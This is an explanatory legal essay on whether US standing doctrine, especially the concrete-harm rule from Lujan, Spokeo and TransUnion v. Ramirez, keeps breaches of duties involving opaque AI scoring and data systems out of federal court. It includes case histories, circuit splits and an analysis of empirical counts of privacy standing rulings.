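# Whether the concrete-harm rule for lawsuits shields opaque AI processes from legal review

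## What standing is and why opaque AI raises the question

Standing is the requirement that a plaintiff be the right person to bring a claim. Federal courts in the United States decide whether a plaintiff has standing before they ask whether the defendant broke the law, and they dismiss the claim if the plaintiff lacks it, even if the breach is clear. The word "standing" does not appear in the Constitution, but judges derive the requirement from Article III, which limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". *Article III Standing*, a history of the doctrine by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, traces it to two Supreme Court decisions of the 1920s, which barred people from suing the government over unlawful conduct that had not injured them in particular.

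The usual justification for the standing requirement is the separation of powers. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about credit reports, the U.S. Supreme Court's majority borrowed a question from Justice Antonin Scalia that every plaintiff must be able to answer: "What's it to you?" Someone whose only answer is that the law should be obeyed is asking a judge to choose which violations to pursue, which is the executive's job. The rule's obvious drawback is that sometimes nobody may sue. The Court openly accepted this in 1974, when it held that an injury common to all citizens cannot support a lawsuit.

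The concrete-harm rule is hard to meet when software scores, sorts or records people. A company may owe the people in its database a duty to keep accurate records, to tell them what it holds, or to test its system before use. If the company breaches that duty, most of those people will never find out, and the few who do may not be able to point to a lost job or lost money.

### The three-part test

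Courts take the modern test for standing from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act required federal agencies to consult the government's wildlife authorities before funding work that could threaten a listed species. The Interior Department had decided that this duty did not cover projects abroad, and a conservation group sued to overturn that interpretation. The Court found that the group had no standing, so it did not decide whether the department's interpretation was correct.

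The Court held that a plaintiff must have suffered an injury in fact that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent. The injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct and not to the independent act of someone outside the case (causation). It must also be likely, not merely speculative, that a ruling for the plaintiff would remedy the injury (redressability).

Two members of the group described their travels in sworn statements. Joyce Kelly had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt in 1986 and hoped to return. Amy Skilbred had gone to Sri Lanka in 1981 and wanted to go back to see the elephants and leopards she had missed. When lawyers pressed her for a date, she mentioned the civil war there and said she did not know: "Not next year, I will say. In the future." The Court accepted that wanting to watch an animal is an interest the law recognises,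 but held that "some day" intentions without any plans did not make the harm imminent. Four justices added that a ruling might have changed nothing, since the agencies paying for the projects were not parties to the case and one of them had supplied less than 10 percent of the money for the Sri Lankan project. The majority also refused to treat the missing consultation as an injury in itself, though it added qualifications that matter for AI impact assessments.

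Suppose a woman applies for a job and is rejected after a software vendor gives her a low score. Losing the job is a concrete injury to her personally. Causation is harder to show if she sues the vendor, because she has to connect the rejection to the score, and the vendor will reply that the employer, who is not in the case, made its own decision. Redressability depends on what she asks for. Money would compensate her, but a corrected score might come too late to help.

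The seriousness of an alleged breach is a poor guide to whether a plaintiff has standing. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court let a congressman challenge a rule on counting late-arriving mail ballots without showing that it might make him lose the election, because a candidate has his own stake in a lawful count. Seven months later, the Court considered an order that a preservation group had won, halting most above-ground construction of a new East Wing at the White House. An appeals court had upheld the order, but in *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026) the justices suspended it, over a dissent by the Chief Justice, because the group would probably fail on standing. The group's case rested on one member who expected to visit the neighbourhood about once a month and found the design too big. The Court wrote that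 distaste is not a concrete injury, and her expertise in historic architecture did not change that. It did not decide whether the project was lawful, which is why Molly Roberts (2026) called her article *The Supreme Court's Ballroom Non-Decision*.

### Who has to prove it, and when

The party who wants to be in federal court carries the burden on all three elements, and under *Lujan* that burden grows as the case proceeds. General allegations of injury can be enough in the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss presumes that specific facts support them. At summary judgment, when the judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, the plaintiff must set out those facts in affidavits or other evidence. Kelly and Skilbred fell short at this stage. At trial, the plaintiff must prove any of those facts that the defendant disputes.

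The order of these stages matters when the defendant holds the evidence. Parties obtain each other's documents through discovery, most of which usually comes after the motion to dismiss. A job applicant who only suspects that software scored her therefore needs enough facts for a credible complaint before she can demand the file that would confirm her suspicion. If she gets past that point, discovery may supply the facts she lacked, so the initial burden can be harder for her to meet than the later ones, even though it requires less.

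The applicant must also show standing separately for each claim and each form of relief, as the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *TransUnion*. Damages compensate for past harm, but an injunction governs future conduct, so under *Lujan* a plaintiff seeking one must show a continuing or imminent injury. The applicant might therefore have standing to seek payment for the lost job but not to demand that the vendor test its software, unless she can show that she is likely to face the same software again. This is a problem for people who care more about getting a system examined than about the money.

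### Private rights of action, statutory damages and class actions

A legislature can impose a duty without letting the people it protects sue over a breach. A provision that lets them sue is called a private right of action. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) contains one. The Act governs the accuracy and disclosure of reports about consumers, including reports used in hiring and renting. A company that wilfully violates it owes the consumer either her actual losses or statutory damages of $100 to $1,000, which she can claim without proving how much she lost. Other laws let consumers sue in fewer situations. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021) contrasts the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets consumers sue only if someone accesses or discloses their information without authorization, with a federal privacy bill that would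 have allowed no private suits.

Statutory damages do not settle standing, even when Congress has set the amount owed for a violation whose harm nobody can measure. Under *TransUnion*, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury as well as a right to sue.

Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $1,000. A class action lets one or more named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so small sums add up. For 100,000 job applicants, the FCRA's range totals $10 million to $100 million. Standing can cut that figure sharply, because every class member must have it to recover individual damages. The Supreme Court has not settled whether a judge may approve a damages class that includes uninjured people. It took up that question in a case against the laboratory company Labcorp but dismissed the case in June 2025 without answering it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented and would have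 barred such classes. The federal appeals courts remained divided, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *Supreme Court Dismisses Cert Petition On Uninjured Class Members As Improvidently Granted* (2025). The question matters for AI because separating the applicants a system harmed from those it merely scored may require logs that only the operator has, if the operator kept them.

### Other ways to lose

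People often blame standing when a lawsuit fails for another reason. An applicant who plainly lost a job has standing, but she has no claim under a statute that contains no private right of action. A plaintiff can also lose on the merits, which means the court considered whether the defendant broke the law and found that it had not, or that she had not proved it. A court that dismisses a case for lack of standing does not decide that question.

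Arbitration clauses keep other disputes out of court, even when the injury is concrete. These contract terms send disputes to a private arbitrator and often ban class proceedings. Trade secrecy tends to come up later, when the plaintiff asks for the model, training data or test results and the company objects that competitors could profit from them. A judge can order disclosure on confidential terms, but fighting over it takes time and money. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of disputes over AI systems, found that operators often use deliberate opacity to impede scrutiny and protect commercial interests. It also describes public authorities that claimed to be exempt from the law. In a case about facial recognition in the São Paulo metro, the city argued that the system fell outside Brazil's data protection statute.

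None of these obstacles depends on Article III. If Congress and the courts abandoned the concrete-harm rule tomorrow, all of them would remain.

### Three kinds of opacity

People call an AI process opaque for different reasons, and the reason affects which part of the standing test causes trouble.

People affected by an AI system sometimes do not know that anyone is using it. Job applications are a common example. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a class action begun in a California state court in 2026, two applicants allege that a hiring platform collects data such as social media profiles and location, and scores candidates from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". According to the complaint, employers typically look only at the candidates with high rankings, and thousands of applicants may not know that the company exists. By late April 2026 the case had a docket number in a federal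 court in California (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026), so Article III now applies to it. An applicant's injury may be real, but if she has never heard of the score, she cannot ask how it harmed her.

In other cases everyone may know about the system, but its operator never checked whether it works. When someone applied for credit, the software at issue in *TransUnion* compared the applicant's name with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It used only first and last names, and it flagged thousands of law-abiding Americans. A failure to check is a breach that can cover everyone in a database but hurt only some of them. The others may have only a complaint about how the company runs its business.

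Some AI systems produce output that nobody can explain. A bank's model might refuse a customer a loan. She knows about the model and the refusal, and the bank may have tested the model thoroughly, but no employee can tell her what led to the decision. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) notes that even a system's creators, with access to its source code, training data and parameters, can find it difficult or impossible to say how these combine to form a decision. According to the paper, this problem is likely to remain among the most critical for victims who have to prove causation. The paper is about liability, however, and standing requires less. The injury need only be fairly traceable to the defendant, so the bank's customer may well satisfy Article III and then fail to prove her case.

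A system can be opaque in all these ways at once. An employer may use, without telling applicants, a model that its vendor never tested and cannot explain.

### The argument

Critics have long complained that standing doctrine leaves breaches of the law without a remedy. Paul Schwartz (2024), in *Privacy Standing*, cites the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who argues that the doctrine lets a government breach the Constitution in ways that nobody has the right to challenge in court. Schwartz's own example is a 2013 decision against lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages, because the surveillance was secret. Citron and Solove (2021), in *Standing and Privacy Harms*, argue that the Supreme Court has "essentially nullified" private rights of action in many privacy laws. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), a paper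 on algorithmic accountability, applies *Lujan* and later cases to computational harms and concludes that errors, breaches and even intentional abuse may cause no injury that courts recognise. These scholars think the doctrine is too strict, and the Court's majority would answer that private plaintiffs have never been responsible for enforcing the law in general.

For opaque AI processes, the complaint can take the form of an argument with three premises:

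1. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury.
2. Many breaches of duties about AI processes cause no injury that a plaintiff can show.
3. No other court or official reviews those breaches.
4. So those breaches escape review.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each premise needs examination. How much premise 1 excludes depends on what "concrete" means, especially for harms that are neither physical nor financial. Premise 2 groups breaches that hurt nobody with breaches that hurt people who cannot prove it, and the two may not deserve the same response. Premise 3 is the broadest because it covers every state court and regulator, and state judges disagree even with one another. On June 4, 2026, a California appeals court held that state law requires no concrete injury for FCRA claims in state court. *California Courts of Appeal Split on State Law Standing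 Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reports that the ruling deepened an existing division among the state's courts of appeal.

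## What counts as a concrete injury

Physical injuries and lost money are clearly concrete. A false database entry or a score that no employer ever saw is harder to classify. For decades, plaintiffs with such complaints could rely on the statute they sued under. In 1973 the Supreme Court had written that Congress may create legal rights "the invasion of which creates standing", even if no injury would exist without the statute. Chemerinsky (2021), in *What's Standing After TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, traces how the Court narrowed that principle in two FCRA cases that each began with a company holding false information about a man.

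### Spokeo v. Robins

Spokeo ran a website that compiled reports on individuals. Thomas Robins alleged that his report was wrong about his job, his marital status and whether he had children, and he sued on behalf of himself and others in the same position. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the case go ahead because Robins alleged that Spokeo had violated a right Congress had given him.

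In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court voted 6–2 to send the case back because the Ninth Circuit had checked only whether the injury was particularized. *Lujan* had required an injury that is "concrete and particularized". According to Chemerinsky, the Court had never before treated the two as separate requirements. An injury is particularized if it affects the plaintiff personally, as a false report about Robins did. It is concrete if it is "real" and not "abstract". The Court added that intangible harms can be concrete, and that judges should look to history and the judgment of Congress to decide which ones are. A "bare procedural violation" that causes no concrete harm does not qualify.

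The justices left open whether Robins's injury was concrete. In 2017, the Ninth Circuit decided that it was, because the false information was available on Spokeo's website, so his case could proceed. Other courts had to decide how much weight to give history and Congress. *TransUnion, Article III, and Expanding the Judicial Role* (Phillips, 2022) sorts their answers into three groups. Some judges largely deferred to Congress. Others looked for a similar harm in older case law and gave Congress's view little weight. A third group asked whether the statute protected the individual plaintiff or the public at large. In 2021, the Supreme Court's majority took the second approach, and Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent for the third.

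### The false terrorist alerts

TransUnion is one of the three big American credit reporting agencies. In 2002 it began selling its terrorist-list check as an extra service to businesses, which generally may not deal with anyone on the Treasury Department's list. The company knew that comparing names alone produced errors. In 2005 Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, sued after a car dealer received a report that matched her with Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. The jury found for Cortez and added a handwritten note urging TransUnion to overhaul its business practices. By Justice Thomas's account, the company still did not compare birth dates, but it stopped flagging merely similar names and replaced "match" with "potential match".

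In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law. After they agreed on a price, the dealer ran a credit check. A salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell him the car because he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy it in her own name. The next day he asked TransUnion for his file. The company sent him the file and a summary of his legal rights, but left out the terrorist-list alert. In a second letter, it told him that his name was a potential match for one on the list, but left out the summary of rights. Ramirez consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico.

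Ramirez sued in 2012. He claimed that TransUnion had not followed reasonable procedures to keep his file accurate, that one of its mailings had omitted part of his file, and that the other had omitted the summary. He sued on behalf of everyone to whom the company had sent a similar second letter between January and July 2011, 8,185 people in all. Before the trial, both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them, including Ramirez, to potential creditors during those seven months, and had sent none on the other 6,332. Ramirez told the jury about the dealership, but his side presented no evidence about what had happened to anyone else.

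The jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken the law on all three counts. It awarded each class member $7,337.30, of which $984.22 was statutory damages and the rest punitive. The total for the class was more than $60 million. The Ninth Circuit reduced the punitive damages, lowering the total to about $40 million. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment in June 2021 by five votes to four.

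On the accuracy claim, the majority held that the 1,853 had suffered a concrete injury. Courts have long given a remedy for defamation, which is telling a third party a damaging falsehood about someone. TransUnion objected that "potential match" was literally true. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, answered that the harm of being called a potential terrorist is close enough to the harm of being called a terrorist.

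The 6,332 class members lost because defamation requires publication, and TransUnion had not shown their alerts to any creditor. Kavanaugh compared the alerts to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. The plaintiffs also argued that the company had published the alerts to its own employees and to the vendors that printed its letters, but the majority found that they had raised this too late. It added that even the precedents they cited generally required evidence that someone had read the document, not merely processed it.

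The 6,332 also argued that they had faced a risk that TransUnion would send out the alerts later. The majority accepted that an imminent and substantial risk can support an injunction, but held that it cannot by itself support damages. In Kavanaugh's example, a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver has nothing to sue over if he never hits her. The majority left open whether distress about a risk might itself count as an injury, because nobody had shown that the 6,332 knew about the alerts.

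The 6,332 plaintiffs' best argument was that many of their reports had probably reached a lender. The agreement on who had received the reports covered only seven of the 46 months for which they sought damages, and all of them had asked for copies of their files, which people usually do when they are about to apply for credit. Kavanaugh called this "a serious argument" but rejected it because their lawyers could have tried to contact class members and find out. Some of the 6,332 may well have been denied a loan or a car without anyone proving it, so the case does not show that all of them were unharmed.

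Only Ramirez had standing on the two mailing claims. The majority found no evidence that any other class member had opened the letters, or that a better letter would have led them to correct their files. It described the breach as a matter of format, because the consumers had received all the required information, in two envelopes. It also noted that the consumers had identified no "downstream consequences", a phrase that lower courts later disagreed about.

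The Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, which could consider whether it should still proceed as a class action. At the Ninth Circuit's rate of $4,921.10 per person, awards to the 1,853 class members would total about $9.1 million. This figure is rough because the rate covered three violations, and everyone except Ramirez now had standing for only one.

### The historical-analogue test

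The resulting test has two stages. If the defendant has caused the plaintiff physical or monetary harm, the injury is concrete. If the harm is intangible, the court asks whether the plaintiff has identified what the U.S. Supreme Court called "a close historical or common-law analogue" for it. Common law is the body of rules that judges have built up case by case. Kavanaugh gave three examples of intangible harms that he treated as having always counted: damage to reputation, disclosure of private information, and intrusion upon seclusion (prying into someone's private affairs). Harms specified by the Constitution, such as a restriction of free speech, may count too.

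The match need not be an "exact duplicate", but courts may not loosen the test to fit modern beliefs about which lawsuits they should hear. Congress's view that something is harmful may be "instructive". Congress can give legal protection against a harm that already exists in the real world, but it cannot turn a harmless act into an injury by passing a law.

Courts compare injuries, so a plaintiff can sue over a new statutory right if its violation caused a harm similar to one courts have traditionally recognized. The common law did not require companies to follow reasonable procedures when compiling credit files, but the 1,853 class members had standing to enforce that statutory duty because its breach had damaged their reputations.

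### Why the majority insists on harm

Kavanaugh illustrated the principle with a factory in Maine that pollutes a neighbour's land. The neighbour may sue, but a woman in Hawaii may not, even if Congress passes a law entitling her to damages, because the pollution has not harmed her. If Congress could authorise her suit, it could let almost anyone sue almost any company over almost any breach of federal law. Enforcement would then pass from the executive, whose officials answer to voters, to private plaintiffs and their lawyers.

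He also worried about paying people who had lost nothing. If the 6,332 won, he wrote, many would "first learn that they were 'injured' when they received a check". He imagined a law that gives every American citizen an individual right to clean air and $100 from any business that violates any pollution law. With more than 300 million citizens, a single violation could cost over $30 billion, however little damage it did. A company that runs software on millions of people faces a similar risk on a smaller scale, because one untested update could breach a duty to all of them at once.

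The verdict against TransUnion supports this concern less than its size suggests. Only about $8 million of the $60 million was statutory damages, and the rest was punitive. Judges can reduce punitive damages without denying anyone standing, as the Ninth Circuit did in this case. Congress could also limit how much a class may recover. Neither step would answer Kavanaugh's objection of principle, which applies to one class member's $984 in statutory damages as much as to the total.

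### The dissents

Justice Thomas dissented, joined by Justices Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. He began with the period when the Constitution was adopted, when a person whose private right had been violated could sue without proving any damage. A landowner, for example, could sue a trespasser who had merely walked across his field. Plaintiffs had to prove damage only when they sued over a duty owed to the whole community, such as a rule against overgrazing public land. Congress relied on the same distinction when it created new rights. In 1790, it let copyright holders collect a fixed sum from infringers without proving a financial loss. The phrase "injury in fact" entered standing law only in 1970, and at first it gave plaintiffs an additional basis for suing.

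On this view the class had an easy case, because the FCRA's duties run to the individual consumer and the jury had found that TransUnion broke them. Thomas also thought the majority had misread the facts. He argued that the mailings were not merely in the wrong format, since the jury had found that the company wilfully failed to disclose the alerts. He considered the risk of harm sufficient because TransUnion had sent creditors false alerts about nearly a quarter of the class within seven months.

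The majority replied to Thomas's history that Congress rarely let unharmed people sue until the twentieth century, so courts had little reason to insist on harm. It also replied that his test would be easy to get around, since Congress could describe a duty to the public as a duty to each individual, as in the clean-air example. The second reply is stronger. Thomas would turn away a plaintiff who sues over a public duty, but he says little in his opinion about what would stop Congress from relabelling that duty.

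Kagan wrote separately and took a position between the two. She accepted the holding in *Spokeo* that a plaintiff needs a real harm or a risk of one, but thought Congress is better placed than judges to recognise such harms. In her view, courts should override Congress only if it "could not reasonably have thought" the suit would help to compensate or prevent a harm. She also found it odd to call the risk to the 6,332 speculative, because TransUnion's business was selling credit reports to third parties.

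Suppose a statute gives each job applicant the right to have scoring software tested before it is used on her, and awards her $500 if the vendor skips the test. If a vendor scores her with untested software but never passes the score on, she would lose under the majority's rule. Thomas would let her sue because the vendor owed the duty to her. Kagan probably would too, because Congress could reasonably expect such suits to prevent bad scores. If the statute instead required the vendor to file its test results with an agency and allowed any citizen to sue, Thomas would agree with the majority that a plaintiff must show more than a breach of the statute.

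### Testing the rule against its critics

Chemerinsky warned that the test, taken literally, would prevent people from enforcing any federal right that has no counterpart in older law. No common-law rule gave people access to government documents or unpaid family leave, and none stopped employers from using child labour or restaurants from turning away Black customers. He also pointed to injuries that the Court has accepted without any historical analogue, including being unable to observe an endangered animal and being separated from relatives whom a travel ban keeps out of the country.

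Parts of the opinion suggest that the majority did not intend anything so drastic. The majority cited discriminatory treatment as an example of a harm that Congress may protect against. It also distinguished, without questioning, two earlier decisions that let people sue for information under public-disclosure laws. Chemerinsky recognised a possible narrower reading, under which courts turn away only plaintiffs whose harm they consider too slight. He objected that this reading leaves judges to rank the rights Congress has created according to their own preferences.

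In *Standing and Privacy Harms*, Solove and Citron make a related complaint that the analogue requirement is vague. They compare it to a game of horseshoes in which close counts but nobody has said how close. They also doubt that the common law is stable enough to serve as a measure. The privacy torts that Kavanaugh listed as traditional (a tort is a wrong for which one person can sue another) grew out of an 1890 law review article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. No court adopted them for more than a decade, and they became established only in the mid-twentieth century, a few decades before the FCRA, which had been in force for about fifty years when the Court decided *TransUnion*.

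Solove and Citron also argue that the majority overlooked how errors in data cause harm. A person who knows that her credit file contains a serious mistake will put off applying for a loan or a job until she has corrected it, and by then she may have lost the chance. This harm is real even if the file never leaves the company. But it depends on her knowing about the mistake, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the 6,332 knew. The argument therefore does little for people who don't know that an AI system has misjudged them.

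They add that Congress gave consumers the right to sue under the FCRA in exchange for severe limits on their privacy and defamation claims under state law. On their account, the Court cancelled one side of that bargain. For the 6,332 class members, the loss was smaller than this suggests, because a defamation claim would also have required publication.

Phillips, a practising lawyer, attacked the ruling on different grounds in the journal of the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. He admires *Lujan* and thinks *TransUnion* departed from it. He argues that "concrete and particularized" was one idea in *Lujan*, meant to exclude complaints that everyone shares. On his reading, the woman in Hawaii loses because the pollution happened to someone else, and courts need not ask separately whether her injury is concrete. In his view, judges who ask whether a personal injury is also serious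 enough are making policy, which is the legislature's job.

He also doubts that the rule protects the executive. Article III does not bind state courts, so a plaintiff whom a federal judge turns away can often bring the same federal claim in state court. The executive has no more control over enforcement than before. This is a strong objection to the majority's main reason, at least where a state court will take the case. It does not resolve the clean-air example, because Phillips, like Thomas, needs a way to tell a private right from a public one that Congress has relabelled as private.

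Both sides therefore want to keep out plaintiffs with no connection to the breach, but they disagree about whether judges or Congress should decide when a personal connection is enough. Most duties about AI systems fall into this disputed area. Someone an AI system has scored has a closer connection to a skipped test of that system than the woman in Hawaii has to a factory in Maine, but may be unable to name any harm the breach caused them.

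### How close is close enough

The majority required a close analogue without explaining how to measure closeness, and the appeals courts have adopted different methods. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, uses the strictest. In *Hunstein v. Preferred Collection & Management Services* (2022), a debt collector had sent a man's personal information to an outside vendor. He sued under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which restricts whom a collector may contact about a debt, and compared his injury to the tort of public disclosure of private facts. The full court checked the comparison element by element. That tort requires that the information reach the public or be substantially certain to reach it. Telling one vendor did not satisfy this essential element, so the court held that he had no concrete injury.

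Two other circuits compare the kind of harm. *Garey v. James S. Farrin, P.C.* (2022) involved the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which limits the use of motor vehicle records. The Fourth Circuit held that plaintiffs need not prove every element of an old tort to have standing under a modern statute. It considered the types of harm that the common law protected against, not the exact point at which each became serious enough to sue over. The plaintiffs had standing because the statute protected their right to be left alone, as older privacy law had.

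In *Barclift v. Keystone Credit Services* (2024), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, expressly rejected the element-by-element method. As in *Hunstein*, a debt collector had shared the plaintiff's information with a mailing vendor. The court instead asked whether the harm was of the same kind as public disclosure, and still found no standing. Judge Paul Matey dissented.

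The choice of method therefore matters less than the debate suggests, at least when data goes only to a contractor. This is relevant to AI because companies often send personal data to outside vendors for processing. An applicant whose only complaint was that transfer would probably lose in either court.

A court can use a lenient method and still find no concrete injury. In *O'Leary v. TrustedID, Inc.* (2023), a website set up by a subsidiary of the credit agency Equifax required people to enter six digits of their social security number to check whether a data breach had affected them. A South Carolina statute forbids websites to demand six or more digits unless they also require a password or similar safeguard. The Fourth Circuit thought it "certainly odd" that the company had not complied, but found that the plaintiff had alleged nothing resembling a privacy harm that courts have traditionally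 recognized.

Two courts can also disagree when they apply the same statute to similar technology. The California Invasion of Privacy Act, for example, prohibits secret interception of communications. In 2023, one federal court in California dismissed a suit under the act over the tracking of visitors to JetBlue's website, because information about flight prices was not personal enough. Another let a suit against Disney under the same act proceed, because it considered a record of pages viewed, searches and purchases sufficiently personal.

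In *What Now?* (2026), Claire Wilson describes the circuits as points on a spectrum and asks the Supreme Court to resolve the split. Under her proposed test, a judge would identify the harm the older tort was meant to prevent, then ask whether the facts alleged are similar in kind. The Court declined to review *Barclift* in 2024. Its 2026 rulings on mail ballots and the White House ballroom did not concern a statutory right against a private company, and Wilson treats the split as unresolved.

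### What the counts show

Critics predicted that *TransUnion* would close the federal courts to many privacy plaintiffs. Hua (2026), in *How Close Is Close Enough*, tested this prediction by counting rulings from 2018 to 2024. Two searches of Westlaw, a legal database, produced 824 opinions and orders. Hua removed irrelevant cases and those that a higher court had later overturned, which left 579 data privacy rulings in which the plaintiff relied on at least one statute and the court decided whether there was a concrete injury. She read and coded each one, counting a case as a success if the court found a concrete injury for any claim or plaintiff.

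Courts found a concrete injury in 63.4 percent of the rulings before *TransUnion* and 56.9 percent afterwards. The rate fell to 47.5 percent in 2022, rose to 55.9 percent in 2023 and reached 63.3 percent in 2024, about the same as before the decision. Hua suggests that judges may have read the decision strictly at first, and that lawyers then learned to write better complaints.

Hua's breakdown by statute points to another explanation. Under the debt-collection act, the success rate fell from 71.9 to 24.5 percent, while the number of rulings tripled, raising their share of the sample from a seventh to more than a quarter. Hua gives no totals without these cases, so the third row of the table below was calculated for this report by subtracting them from her figures. With them removed, the overall fall becomes a rise.

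| Rulings that found a concrete injury, from Hua's data | Before *TransUnion* | After *TransUnion* |
|---|---|---|
| All statutes | 142 of 224 (63.4%) | 202 of 355 (56.9%) |
| Fair Debt Collection Practices Act | 23 of 32 (71.9%) | 24 of 98 (24.5%) |
| All rulings except debt collection (author's calculation) | 119 of 192 (62.0%) | 178 of 257 (69.3%) |
| FCRA | 29 of 62 (46.8%) | 21 of 35 (60.0%) |
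| Telephone Consumer Protection Act (unwanted calls and texts) | 44 of 56 (78.6%) | 33 of 37 (89.2%) |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | 13 of 22 (59.1%) | 9 of 17 (52.9%) |
| California Invasion of Privacy Act | 8 of 9 (88.9%) | 22 of 35 (62.9%) |
| Video Privacy Protection Act | 1 of 1 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

Neither the overall fall nor the adjusted rise is large enough to rule out chance. By a standard test for comparing two percentages (also the author's calculation), a gap of either size would occur by chance about one time in eight or nine. The drop in debt-collection cases is far too large to be explained that way. Much of it comes from one type of argument. After *TransUnion*, plaintiffs in 42 of these rulings compared their injury to public disclosure, as the plaintiff in *Hunstein* had done, and only one succeeded. Of the 28 who relied on intrusion upon seclusion,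 14 succeeded. In one of those cases, a collector had sent a letter to a woman who preferred email, and the court held that a single unwanted letter was enough.

The debt-collection cases also distort the results by circuit. The Eleventh Circuit has the strictest method, yet its success rate rose from 53.1 to 61.5 percent. The rate fell from 64.9 to 42.2 percent in the Third Circuit and from 73.3 to 42.3 percent in the Fourth, although both use the more generous comparison. In the Second Circuit, which includes New York, it fell from 100 to 41.7 percent, but the earlier figure rests on seven rulings. In the Ninth Circuit, it rose from 58.0 to 71.6 percent. Without the debt-collection cases, the Third Circuit's fall becomes a small rise, from 14 of 26 to 15 of 26 (again the author's calculation). The Fourth Circuit's rate still drops, from 11 of 14 to 9 of 17, but there are too few cases to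 prove much. A circuit's success rate thus reflects both which statutes people sue under there and how its judges measure closeness.

The FCRA figures are the most relevant to AI systems that score people. The success rate rose, but the number of rulings fell from 62 to 35. Judges may have become more receptive, or lawyers may have stopped bringing weak FCRA claims to federal court, which could raise the success rate even if the rule became stricter. The count is consistent with either explanation.

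Hua also reviews a study by Christopher Muhawe and Masooda Bashir (2023), which examined data privacy cases from 2000 to 2020 and found that courts saw no recognisable injury in nearly 60 percent of them. District courts found standing in 45.3 percent of cases before *Spokeo* and 37.5 percent after it, a statistically significant drop. The later figure is well below Hua's 63.4 percent, although the periods overlap. Hua includes only cases with a statutory claim and counts partial wins, which may explain some of the gap. The drop also suggests that plaintiffs may have become less likely to establish standing in 2016, before her count begins.

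Noelle Wilson and Amanda Reid (2025) found that between 2021 and 2023, 60 percent of plaintiffs who alleged intangible harm from a data breach established an injury in fact. This is close to Hua's figure for the years after *TransUnion*, but the study has no earlier baseline, so it cannot show whether the decision changed anything.

All these studies count rulings, so they miss disputes that settle, that have to go to arbitration, or that people take to state court because they expect to fail in a federal one. Cases that defendants move from state to federal court also complicate the counts. As Hua notes, the parties may then swap positions, with the plaintiff arguing that she has no concrete injury so that the case will go back. Her searches also missed some relevant rulings. The largest omission is probably the people who never sued because they did not know that a company had a file on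 them, and opaque AI processes are likely to add to their number.

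## Inaccurate data that may never have been read

The FCRA requires companies that sell reports about consumers to "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The duty covers how a company works as well as what it reports. For example, a company might have to compare birth dates as well as names before flagging someone as a possible terrorist. Because the aim is to prevent errors, that check has to be in place before any lender or landlord asks for a report.

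A consumer who sues over careless methods must also prove that they produced an inaccurate report, as the Seventh Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, explained in a suit against Equifax. After *TransUnion*, to seek damages in federal court she must also show that the error reached someone outside the company or harmed her in some other way. The risk that the error will spread is not enough, because an error that nobody has seen or used has not yet done any harm.

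A company can therefore breach its duty before the consumer can sue. For example, the company should have checked its matching rules in January, but the consumer can sue only if a false report goes out in June. The prospect of paying damages over the June report still gives the company a reason to check in January. The strength of that reason depends on how many people can prove that an error about them got out, and on what courts accept as proof.

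### When an error leaves the file

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., drew this distinction three years before *TransUnion*, in a case about truck drivers. The Department of Transportation keeps a database of drivers' safety records and must by law make it as accurate as practical. Between 2010 and 2013, state authorities cited five drivers for safety violations. One was acquitted at trial, and state courts dismissed the citations against the other four. The database kept listing the citations because at the time it showed only the original charge, not the outcome in court. Four of the drivers asked for a correction, and state officials refused.

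The Department had shared the records of two drivers, Klint Mowrer and Fred Weaver, with prospective employers. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. United States Department of Transportation* (2018), Judge Tatel held that those two could seek damages but that the other three drivers had no standing. He found no traditional injury based on an error in a record that was never shared. He also read the statutes as suggesting that Congress was concerned about the release of false records, not merely their existence. The Supreme Court took the same view in *TransUnion*.

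The drivers also wanted an order to purge the database. All five lost on that point, because employers could see inspection records for only three years and the disputed citations were older than that by the time the court ruled. But Tatel added that a false entry might cause concrete harm without leaving a government database, "depending on how that information is to be used". If an agency let software pick drivers for extra inspections, a false entry could delay a driver at the roadside for hours even if no outsider ever saw it.

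Errors can also harm people by discouraging them from applying for credit, as Solove and Citron argued. On February 10, 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims of a plaintiff who said this had happened to her. She alleged that two credit agencies had listed a defaulted student loan opened without her consent, and that she had never applied for credit because she thought it would be futile. According to Orrick InfoBytes' *Judge dismisses FCRA credit reporting dispute, rejects 'futility exception'* (2026), the judge reasoned that an error the agencies had never shared caused no concrete harm. She might have had standing if she had applied anyway, since lenders would then have received the false report. It is strange to require applications she expected to fail, although a judge can't easily tell a consumer who gave up on credit from one who never wanted it.

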